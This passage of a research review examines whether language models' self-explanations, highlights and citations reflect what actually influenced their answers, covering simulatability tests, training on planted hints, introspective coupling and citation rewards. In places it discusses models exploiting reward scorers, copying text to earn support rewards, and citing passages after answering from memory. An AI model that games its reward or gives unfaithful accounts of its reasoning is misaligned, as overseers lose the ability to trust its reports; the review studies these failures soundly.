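|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models' own explanations were more useful than those from other models, even stronger ones. The researchers infer that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. The Gemma models had the smallest advantage, but they don't write out reasoning before answering, so their result counts against the objection that a model might simply be summarising such reasoning.

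Privileged access may explain the difference, but it may also arise because the other models wrote their explanations for their own answers, not for the answer of the model under test. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude mentioned a combination of pay, position, age and education. When the employee's education and time at the company both increased, the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly from GPT-5.2's explanation and wrongly from Claude's, though Claude's explanation may have been an accurate account of its own answer.

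The paper concludes that self-explanations contain information that no one could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. The experiment doesn't show this, because the outside models had no record of how the model under test had answered other questions. A fairer comparison would give the outside models a few hundred of GPT-5.2's earlier answers before asking them to explain the new one. Some training studies make a similar comparison, between a model and other models trained on its behaviour.

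Another possibility, which Mayne and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of the work, is that models learned facts about themselves during training. A model could then know that it tends to rely on job tenure without observing how it reached a particular answer. A model may also name the features it relied on simply because the same weights process the same profile both times.

Whatever the cause, the advantage of a model's own explanations is small, since explanations by other models provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of what helped the observers was therefore general information about the question, which another capable model could supply. Similarly, words marked by people passed the deletion tests, although the annotators knew nothing about the model.

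### Highlighted sentences and single words

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) is the study that most directly compares highlights with other explanations. It used SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which the passage doesn't answer. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, a model answered one question, and the observer, GPT-5 mini, predicted the model's answer to the other.

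The highlights came from a program called MExGen rather than from the model itself. MExGen ranked sentences and words by how much altering them affected the model's answer. A template then turned this ranking into a statement that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence, quoted in full. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

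| Explanation | Llama 3, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence and word, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

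Single highlighted words were useless because they could repeat part of the model's answer. When asked who patented a certain engine in 1805, the model answered "Arthur Woolf", and the top highlighted word was "Arthur". More generally, Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that single highlighted words can't show connections between parts of the input, such as a name that appears in both a claim and the evidence for it.

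The results for sentences look much better, but they may have little to do with what influenced the model. Hong and Roth say the observer sees the whole input, but the prompts they print for it omit the passage and contain only the two questions, the model's first answer and, where applicable, the explanation. If these prompts are complete, a quoted sentence helps by giving the observer part of a passage it otherwise can't see.

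One of their examples fits this reading. The observer had to predict a model's answer about the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine, which the passage doesn't mention. Without an explanation, it predicted 1890. In its reasoning about the first question, the model had noted that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. Given this reasoning, the observer correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable.

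Hong and Roth tested whether a random sentence from the passage would help as much. For the Llama model, it added 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked sentence, so the ranking mattered. But two questions about the same short passage often concern the same part of it, and a sentence that answers one may well help with the other. Even an observer with the whole passage could benefit, because the highlight narrows where to look. A better control would be a sentence that a search program picks by matching it to the first question and answer, without measuring the model.

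Two further results suggest that the benefit of highlighted sentences is fragile. With DeepSeek-R1 as the observer, the top sentence added only 3.9 points for the Llama model, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9. Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each of the three models' answers, with or without their explanations, then tested it with the passage but no explanation. Adding highlighted sentences to the training changed its exact-match score by −1.0 to 0.2 points. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised the score by 15.3 points when the small model imitated Llama and 3.3 when it imitated Mistral.

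### Reasoning from another model

Step-by-step reasoning was the most useful explanation, but much of its benefit didn't depend on which model had written it. When the observer predicted Llama's answers, Llama's own reasoning added 24.0 points, Qwen's added 22.8 and Mistral's added 19.0. For the other two models, their own reasoning added only 0.4 to 2.2 points more than another model's. On average, another model's reasoning provided 87% to 94% of the benefit, close to the range for the short profiles. Hong and Roth conclude that the reasoning mainly conveys information about the task, and that a smaller part of it is specific to the model.

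The reasoning in this study was also brief, averaging 31 to 36 words. Longer reasoning may be less useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen models' explanations to the user averaged 135 words and helped observers more than their full written reasoning, which averaged 722 words.

### People gain more confidence than accuracy

Highlights are usually meant for people, who may benefit from them less than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

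Observer models gained far more from such explanations, about 30 points on average for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These figures probably overstate how much the models learned, because an observer model could decline to predict, and the explanations may have made the weaker one decline less often. Without explanations, it was right on only 40.5% of one type of yes-or-no question, worse than guessing.

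### Useful but not causal

An observer may also ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* with text classifiers, such as one that sorts biographies by occupation. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so an observer that always chose the correct label would score 50%. Observers that knew only the task and the labels scored above 70% on several datasets, so they often made the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations, including importance scores for words, changed their predictions little. A small gain therefore doesn't prove that a highlight is uninformative.

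Replacing the labels with codes such as "Class_0" prevented this shortcut but created another. The best "explanation" then just gave the occupation each code stood for, with no information about how the classifier worked.

A highlight can also improve predictions while identifying the wrong cause. Suppose the imaginary epilepsy model relies on the weekday of the appointment but cites white blood cell counts, and the clinic happens to see its sickest patients on Mondays. High counts and Monday appointments would tend to occur together in real records, so an observer who believed the explanation would predict the model's answers fairly well, even though the counts did not influence them. This is more likely when the related inputs come from real data, which preserves such correlations.

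Conversely, an accurate highlight may not help an observer predict the model's answers to other questions. If a model correctly highlights clause 12 of a lease as the source of the notice period, that may be no help in predicting what it will say about the deposit. Hong and Roth's test has this limitation because it changes the question and keeps the passage. To test whether the model relied on the highlighted text, an experimenter would keep the question and change the document. An observer who knows that the model relied on clause 12, and not on the summary, should be able to predict which edit will change the answer.

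The best evidence for self-explanations also comes from profiles with a dozen features that fit in a few lines, while a long document such as a lease contains far more text that might have influenced the answer. The explanations were also free text, so they could describe how a feature affected the answer, which a highlight can't do. Even with BBQ's short scenarios about social bias, the normalized gain was only 9.4% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.9% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

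In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed an observer, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit to it, and had it estimate how likely the edit was to change the model's behaviour. Most of the prompts came from real users. In one case, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers tested three tools that read a model's internal activations, and none improved the observer's predictions.

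They excluded tools that alter the input, because an observer with such a tool could run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Highlights computed from deletions come from such experiments, so a fair test of them would need edits that differ from the deletions used to compute the highlight.

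## Training models to report what influenced them

Researchers can also use the results of deletions and edits to train a model to report what influenced its answers. The trained model can produce such a report in one run, without a new experiment for each answer. Models with this training often give far more accurate reports than models without it, but researchers disagree about whether the reports draw on anything that an outside model couldn't learn.

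### From an experiment to a training example

Suppose a model reads a lease and answers that the notice period is two months. The experimenter deletes clause 12, asks again in a new session, and gets the answer "one month". These two runs provide one training example, which contains the lease, the original question, a further question about how the answer would change without clause 12, and the correct reply, "It would change to one month." If the second answer had also been two months, the correct reply would be "It would stay the same."

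A program can produce thousands of these examples without anyone judging what a good explanation looks like. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the average of

loss = −log p(correct reply | input, question about the deleted part)

which makes the correct replies more probable.

These replies describe necessity, so even a perfectly trained model would fail to report text that it used but didn't need.

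### Naming the most influential word

A variant of this recipe trains the model to produce a highlight directly. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained two older models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2. The models judged whether tweets were positive or negative, sorted news headlines by topic, and decided whether one sentence followed from another. The researchers redacted one word at a time and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They then used the most influential word to write an example explanation in one of three styles. For "I hate waking up early", the model learned to name "hate", to return the sentence with "hate" redacted, or to replace "hate" with "love" so that its answer would change.

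To test the explanations, the researchers made the corresponding edit and checked in a new session whether the answer changed. These are the success rates for the larger model before and after training:

| Explanation | Tweets | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redact the word | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
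| Replace the word | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both models, the rate rose in 15 of 18 settings. Training on the correct task labels, without explanations, brought little improvement and often made the models' explanations worse.

A single word seldom decides an answer, so even good rates for naming a word look low. In a sample of the training tweets, redacting the word with the highest measured influence changed the larger model's answer only 30.4% of the time. The trained model's rate of 25.5% is therefore close to the best it could have learned from these examples.

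Some of the improvement carried over to tasks and styles outside the training. After training on naming words in tweets, the larger model also got better at redacting and replacing them. Its success at naming words rose by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on headlines. Training on redacting or replacing words helped much less on new tasks.

Doi and colleagues also tested the models without a word limit. The larger model's success at naming influential words in tweets then rose from 23.4% before training to 43.5% after. The trained models also did better when the researchers compared explanations of the same length, so listing more words doesn't fully explain the gain. That comparison showed no consistent advantage for redaction and replacement.

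In tweets, the trained model named words such as "hate", "love" and "not", which any reader might pick. Doi and colleagues did not train a different model on the same explanations, so their results don't show whether the models learned what influences their own answers or which words tend to influence a classifier.

### Planted hints

Most training studies plant a hint in the prompt so that the experimenter knows which text to remove. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "Hint: The answer is B" to multiple-choice exam questions, choosing the option at random. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to state whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to which option.

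The hint changed the answer to 929 of the 1,395 test questions, or 67%. Before training, the model reported a change in only 8.6% of cases. After training, 83.4% of its reports were entirely correct, up from 8.9%. A report counted as entirely correct only if it gave both the right verdict and the option the model chose without the hint.

The 8.6% probably reflects a default reply more than a judgment about each question. When Karvonen and colleagues asked the same untrained model whether removing a hint would change its answer, it replied yes at least 99% of the time, whether or not the hint had mattered. The two teams used different wordings and formats, and neither default reply gave the user any information.

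*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trains the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. An observer model reads this reasoning and predicts the first model's answer to a changed version of the question. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the observer predicts correctly, for up to ten attempts. Training then favours the reasoning that led to correct predictions. This makes the idea behind the simulatability gain a training goal.

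One experiment removed a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks a certain option is correct. The other used a language model to write a related question, for instance by replacing "most" with "least". For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, training raised the observer's score by up to 35 points on cues but only about 2 points on related questions.

These scores are on different scales. For related questions, Hase and Potts used plain accuracy. For cues, they used

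score = √(share of influential cues detected × share of harmless cues dismissed)

An observer that always predicts "no influence" scores zero on this measure, even if it is usually right because most cues have no influence. The score can therefore rise a lot when the reasoning starts to mention cues.

The tasks also require the model to learn different things. When a cue has changed the answer, the rewritten reasoning only has to say so, but no stock sentence would help an observer predict the answer to a reversed question. The models seem to have learned something fairly specific, since the improvement on cues did not even extend to cues that argued against an option instead of for one.

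### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

In an ordinary conversation, nobody knows in advance which words matter. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE to look for them:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags an unexpected behaviour.
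3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. An independent judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused a model to turn a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story remained a comedy.

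Karvonen and colleagues turned each edit into a yes-or-no question about whether it would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the behaviour's frequency had changed by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed by at most 15. The "no" cases were not obvious, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on about 40,000, with each model answering questions about its own behaviour. The larger model had acted as its own investigator, so its improvement could not have come from imitating a stronger model.

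The researchers then tested the models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test, the user gave an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In another, the prompt contained a cue about the answer to an exam question. The model's answer always agreed with the hint, but in half the cases it would have given that answer anyway, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations for comparison. The accuracies below follow from the error rates that the researchers report:

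| Model | Hint | Untrained | Trained | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | User's opinion | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Exam cue | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | User's opinion | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | Exam cue | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Training helped in every case, but the larger model still rarely said yes, recognising only 11% of the opinions that had changed its verdict. On new conversations, both trained models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Opus did. They also did so on conversations from PETRI, an automated tool that probes models for risky behaviour, although the training data included no PETRI conversations.

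A yes-or-no report helps only if the user already suspects a particular passage. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to give open-ended explanations of their behavior, with weaker results. The larger model's accuracy at citing a hint only when it had influenced the model rose from 59% to 68%. The smaller model learned to cite the user's opinion almost as often when it hadn't influenced the model (82% of cases) as when it had (84%).

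The researchers also gave the free explanations to five observer models, which predicted the effects of edits to new conversations. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Those from the trained models helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Strong observers already predicted well from the conversation alone, so a false claim could hurt their predictions more. Mayne and colleagues got their more favourable results with short profiles.

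### Comparing the model with an outsider

A trained model may report accurately because the training examples taught it how it tends to behave, which any other model could learn from the same examples. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* about temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random as it increases. If another model can tell from a model's garbled text that its temperature is high, the model's own correct report isn't evidence of privileged access.

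For trained reports, the usual test has four steps:

1. Researchers record how a model behaves on many inputs.
2. They train the model to predict these records.
3. They train a different model on exactly the same records.
4. They test both on new inputs.

If the model predicts its own behavior better than the outsider does, the records alone don't explain its success. But the outsider might be worse at the task, so it helps to repeat the test with the roles reversed.

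In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this test on simple properties of a response, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, though both models had been trained on the same facts about Llama. The researchers found no such advantage for long outputs, such as stories. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder's team also found no advantage on planted hints.

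Li and colleagues did find one on hints. In the table, "verdict" covers only whether the answer would change, scored as an average F1 for changed and unchanged answers:

| Model explained | What counts | Trained on itself | Other model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Whole report | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Verdict | 87.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Whole report | 63.8 | 56.7 |
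| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Verdict | 74.2 | 71.3 |

Karvonen and colleagues ran the test with the same pair of models on edits to real conversations, using 23,944 training examples for each. Whichever model the test was about, the other model did as well as that model itself.

### Reports that follow a changing model

Training a model to report on its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the training examples may describe an earlier version of the model. Cheah, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that this can inflate results. A model's reports may seem to improve partly because its decisions shift towards the labels in those older examples.

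Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, examined what happens to the reports when behaviour drifts. They trained Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of labels, with a penalty for changing its ordinary answers:

loss = −log p(correct report) + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

KL divergence measures how far the current answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limited this change but did not prevent it, so for some inputs the old label no longer described the model's behavior.

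In these cases, the reports usually matched the model's current behaviour, even though no training example had described that behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The reports matched 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for judgments of personal disputes, and 63% for requests that the model might refuse depending on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the reports matched the old labels better than the new behaviour.

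One possible explanation is that training had made the model easier for anyone to predict. To check, the researchers trained a copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the changed model's behaviour. The copy's reports about the changed model were right 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model's reports about itself. This is a demanding comparison because the copy started from the same weights as the changed model did.

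In another experiment, Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to ordinary ones. On the nonsense questions, it correctly reported how hints affected its answers 90.5% of the time, though its training included no explanations of those answers. A version not trained on the nonsense questions predicted these answers at chance level.

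When Guo and colleagues used labels from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, Qwen's reports still matched its own behaviour better than either model's original labels, but the reports' accuracy fell to 69%. In a separate experiment, coupling required about 70% of the labels to match the model's current behaviour. That experiment used random errors, whereas Llama's labels follow a consistent pattern, which may be why they worked at a lower rate of agreement. Guo and colleagues call their account of when coupling occurs incomplete.

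### Why the results differ

The disagreement probably comes partly from differences between the tasks. Li and colleagues gave the model the exam question with the hint, without showing its earlier answer, and asked how the answer would change if the hint were removed. The model could work out its own answer without the hint and compare it with the hinted option. An outsider would have to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong and which wrong options it chooses.

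The internal evidence fits this explanation. Guo and colleagues copied activations between runs, as in the experiments on citations, and found that changes that shifted the model's answer also shifted its report. The correlation between the two effects was 0.20 before training and 0.89 after. The trained model therefore seems to reuse the computation that produces its answer when it predicts how that answer would change. This reuse gives the model an advantage over an outsider, but its report is a new prediction rather than a memory of an earlier run.

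A closely related model may share the advantage. Li and colleagues also trained models to describe features (patterns of internal activity) in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its predecessor, Llama 3, described them about as well as Llama 3.1 itself did, scoring 77.0 to Llama 3.1's 76.2, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

This kind of rehearsal is much harder for the behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied. A model must say yes or no to whether an edit changes how often it misreads some code. The answer depends on many long responses, and the model must reply without writing any of them. Binder and colleagues' failure with stories is consistent with this.

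The choice of measure also matters. Much of the advantage in Li and colleagues' results came from naming the new answer. For Llama, the gap was only 2.9 points on the verdict alone, which is all that Karvonen and colleagues asked for.

But a short answer doesn't guarantee an advantage, since Binder's team found none on hints with GPT-4o and Llama. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, a wider range of behaviour may require more training data, because both models must learn how the target usually behaves before any inside information can help. Drift seems a less likely explanation, because Qwen3-8B's predictions did not improve when Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty like Guo's to its training. Testing their self-trained and outside models on Li's exam hints would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the training data.

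### Useful reports without privileged access

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to end each answer with a line listing the supplied information they had relied on, or "none". The training covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, the output of software tools and answers from other AI systems. The researchers do not claim that their models introspect, but a report can be accurate and useful even if an outside observer could have learned to write it.

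To label an example, the researchers ran the model four times without the information. They counted the information as influential if the model had given the answer it pointed to, but gave that answer at most once in the four new runs. If at least three of the new runs gave that answer, or the model had not followed the information in the first place, they counted it as not influential. They then changed only the last line of the model's response to match this result. Their measure was

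balanced accuracy = (share of influential items credited + share of other items not credited) / 2

so a model that always or never credits the information scores 0.50.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on users' suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86. On a larger set of questions, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.79, while eleven frontier models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Most of the frontier models rarely reported following a suggestion. GPT-5 mini reported being influenced by 71% of the suggestions that did influence it, but also by 65% of those that didn't.

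Users gain less than the score of 0.86 suggests. A simple rule, which assumes the suggestion influenced any answer that agrees with it, scored 0.76 to 0.89, because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion swayed them. Users can apply this rule themselves by comparing the answer with the suggestion. It is harder to tell whether a model that agreed with the suggestion would have given the same answer anyway. In those cases the rule can't score above 0.50, while Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77.

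Training also improved the reports for documents unlike those it used. On science questions where passages argued for a false answer, it raised the score from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Before training, the model often credited passages that had made no difference.

However, the training must cover a range of sources. A model trained only on users' suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of software tools, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit only suggestions. Even the full training hardly improved reports about notes in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts.

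When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, its reasoning scored 0.74 for doing so, but its final line stayed at 0.50. A user who sees only the answer would not have benefited from the improvement.

Such reports are mainly useful for saving computation. Testing ten passages by deletion takes at least ten more runs, while a trained model writes its report along with the answer. If a model's privileged access to its own processing adds little, developers could train a separate model to write the reports and leave the answering model unchanged. For high-stakes decisions, Zhou and colleagues still recommend running the model again without each piece of information, because a user may take a report of "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge.

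## Training models to cite the text they used

Zhou and colleagues trained a model to add a separate report of what influenced its answer, but training can also target the citations in the answer. Rewarding only correct answers brought no detectable improvement in Khan and Bhuyan's planting test, so the reward has to score the citations themselves. However, several recent rewards would give the full score to a citation that the model attached after answering from memory.

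### Four kinds of citation reward

A reward can measure four properties of a citation:

| Property | What earns the reward | Can a model earn it without having used the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The citation leads to a real passage | Yes |
| Support | Another model judges that the passage supports the claim | Yes |
| Sufficiency | The passage alone is enough to produce the answer | Yes |
| Necessity | The answer becomes unlikely without the passage | Usually not |

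Developers often combine format and support. *Deep research* systems, which search the web and write long reports, are an example. In *DR Tulu* (2025), the format score is the share of citations that lead to a stored snippet. Another model rates how well the snippets support each claim, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and also checks that they are relevant. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines similar scores:

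citation reward = 0.6 × F1 for support + 0.4 × format score

Neither reward involves running the model without the cited text, so neither can detect post-rationalization.

Testing whether a cited passage is sufficient requires running the model again on that passage alone, but a model that can answer without the passage will give the same answer regardless of which passage it receives. If a different model reads the passage, the test shows only that the passage contains enough for that model to answer, which is close to showing that the passage supports the answer.

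A necessity reward is harder to earn by answering from memory, because deleting the cited text usually doesn't change such an answer. But like any deletion test, it misses text that the model used but didn't need, and a model can earn it by citing most of the document.

### How a support reward can go wrong

Support rewards can also encourage copying and make answers less accurate. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whole answers rather than individual citations, rewarding a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. On a set of general-knowledge questions, that share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and their exact-match score for correctness fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The share of words copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. Copying was an easy way to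 earn the reward because the checker had rejected the model's own sentences 3.7 times as often as copied ones. When the researchers penalised copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

The solution gives a sentence credit only if the model did not copy it, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. Training then compares each sentence with all the others the model wrote for the same question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, a judge not used in training found that the share of unsupported sentences, among sentences the models had not copied, fell by a median of 38%. In a smaller check, human annotators judged 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

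This is good evidence of better support, but not of influence. A sentence the model wrote from memory gets full credit if the passages agree with it. The model gets no credit for a copied sentence, even though a long run of identical words strongly suggests that it took the sentence from the passage.

### SelfCite: removing and isolating the cited sentences

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, built a reward from necessity and sufficiency, using the model's own probabilities. Let r be a statement in the answer, C the document and E the cited sentences. The two parts are:

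necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Unlike the ERASER score of the same name, this sufficiency score is higher for better citations. When the parts are added, log p(r | C) cancels out:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The invented lease from the section on deletion gives the notice period in a summary and again in clause 12. Suppose that both sentences together give "two months" a probability of 0.95, and that a sentence about parking gives it only 0.20. With natural logarithms, the rewards are:

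| Cited text | Probability from the cited text alone | Probability without the cited text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.92 | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| Summary and clause 12 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.56 |
| Parking sentence | 0.20 | 0.95 | −1.56 |

Necessity alone would barely separate the summary (0.02) from the parking sentence (0), because clause 12 repeats the summary. Sufficiency separates them clearly. Citing both copies earns the highest reward, even if the model used only one of them.

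The score gives much less guidance when the model can already answer without the relevant text. If the model gave "two months" a probability of 0.90 without that text, the best citation would score only log(0.95 / 0.90) = 0.05 and the parking sentence −0.05. Small, incidental differences in wording could then determine which citation scores highest.

Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. The first was best-of-ten selection, in which the model writes a statement and then ten candidate citations for it, and a program keeps the candidate with the highest reward. Because the statement doesn't change, this fits the citation to the answer without making the answer depend more on the document.

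They had the model answer 2,000 questions, each paired with a document. They then trained it with SimPO, which makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one. The preferred response had the selected citations, and the rejected one had the same statements with the original citations.

The selected citations tended to be longer, which could have taught the model simply to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to any rejected citations that were shorter. Training with this correction raised the citation F1 on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 71.5. Training without it lowered the score to 60.5 and lengthened the citations from an average of 84 tokens to 153.

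The main test used five sets of long documents in English and Chinese. The starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama already trained to cite, had an average F1 of 73.8. Best-of-ten selection raised this to 77.5, further training raised it to 77.9, and the two together raised it to 79.1. The further training hardly affected answer correctness, which went from 69.6 to 69.8.

GPT-4o scored the citations by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The training used no judgments of support, so the model can't have improved by learning what GPT-4o rates highly. However, the benchmark doesn't measure whether the cited sentences influenced the answer. ContextCite, which estimates influence by randomly deleting parts of the text, scored only 68.9 even with 256 runs per answer, although it was explaining a different model's answers.

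Selected citations have a higher deletion reward by design, but the main results don't show whether the trained model's citations also have a higher one on new documents. A deletion test with a control would show whether they do.

### RSAT: a "faithfulness" score that measures support

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about tables and cite the cells behind each step of their reasoning. The models first learned the format from 1,000 examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning then used this reward:

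reward = answer score + 0.3 × valid cells + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.2 × economy − 1 if the format is broken

"Valid cells" is the share of cited cells that exist in the table, and "economy" falls when a step cites more than three cells. A small language model scores faithfulness by estimating the probability that the values in the cited cells imply the text of the step.

That is support, as this report uses the term. Scoring never involves changing a cell and rerunning the model. If two cells contain the same number, citing either earns the same score, regardless of which one the model read.

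The average faithfulness score rose from 0.224 after the first stage to 0.826 after the second. Without faithfulness in the reward, the score fell from 0.977 to 0.117 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.972 to 0.031 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The same small language model produced the scores in training and in the test, so the test used new questions but measured the same property the models were trained on.

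Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge this circularity and offer two replies. They argue that if the model were merely exploiting the scorer, removing the faithfulness reward would not do so much damage. But a model learns to exploit a scorer by being rewarded for high scores, so removing the reward would cause the same collapse. They also point out that answers improved along with faithfulness, but the part of the reward that scores answers is enough to explain that gain. In their results, Qwen's answer score rose from 0.576 after the first stage to 0.619 with the full reward, and to 0.635 without the faithfulness part.

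These figures also show that the models could answer equally well whether or not the cells they cited supported their reasoning, so it is doubtful that the cited reasoning determined the answers. However, the models had the table throughout and could have read the right cells without citing them.

The researchers also conclude that attribution must be part of the reasoning, because adding it afterwards failed. When models answered first and then tried to list the cells they had used, fewer than 13% of their responses had a valid format, and most of the failures were empty or in ordinary prose. But these models had received neither stage of training, and untrained models also broke the format in most cases when they cited cells as they reasoned. The result shows that small untrained models are bad at this output format, but it is weak evidence about whether citations added later are less accurate.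 A fair test of timing would first teach the models the format for adding citations afterwards.

### ReFact: facts that are enough to answer

In *REFACT*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to restate facts from a long document in their reasoning before they answer. In one example, the question is which body of water is near the birthplace of the footballer George Mills. The trained model restates that Mills was born in Deptford and that Deptford is on the south bank of the Thames, then answers "River Thames". The untrained model also found both facts, but kept looking and answered "Deptford Creek".

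After supervised training on examples from a larger model, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using the correct format, answering correctly, and restating facts that met two criteria. The facts had to appear among those the dataset marks as evidence (traceability), and a separate model had to reach the correct answer from them alone (answerability).

Answerability is a form of sufficiency, but it is tested with GPT-4o rather than the model being trained. It shows that the restated facts are enough for GPT-4o to answer, though GPT-4o may already know some of the answers. The trained model could still have chosen its answer from other text before restating any facts.

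Together, these two rewards improved answer scores only slightly. With rewards for format and correctness only, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 54.8 across five sets of questions, and an 8-billion-parameter one averaged 57.5. Adding the traceability reward lowered the averages to 54.4 and 56.5, and adding the answerability reward as well raised them to 55.3 and 58.4.

The complete training had a clearer effect on what the models restated. The larger model restated an average of 7 facts per question instead of 22, and its citation F1 against the marked evidence rose from 41.2 to 51.0. Citation F1 is similar to the traceability reward, and both concern which text is good evidence.

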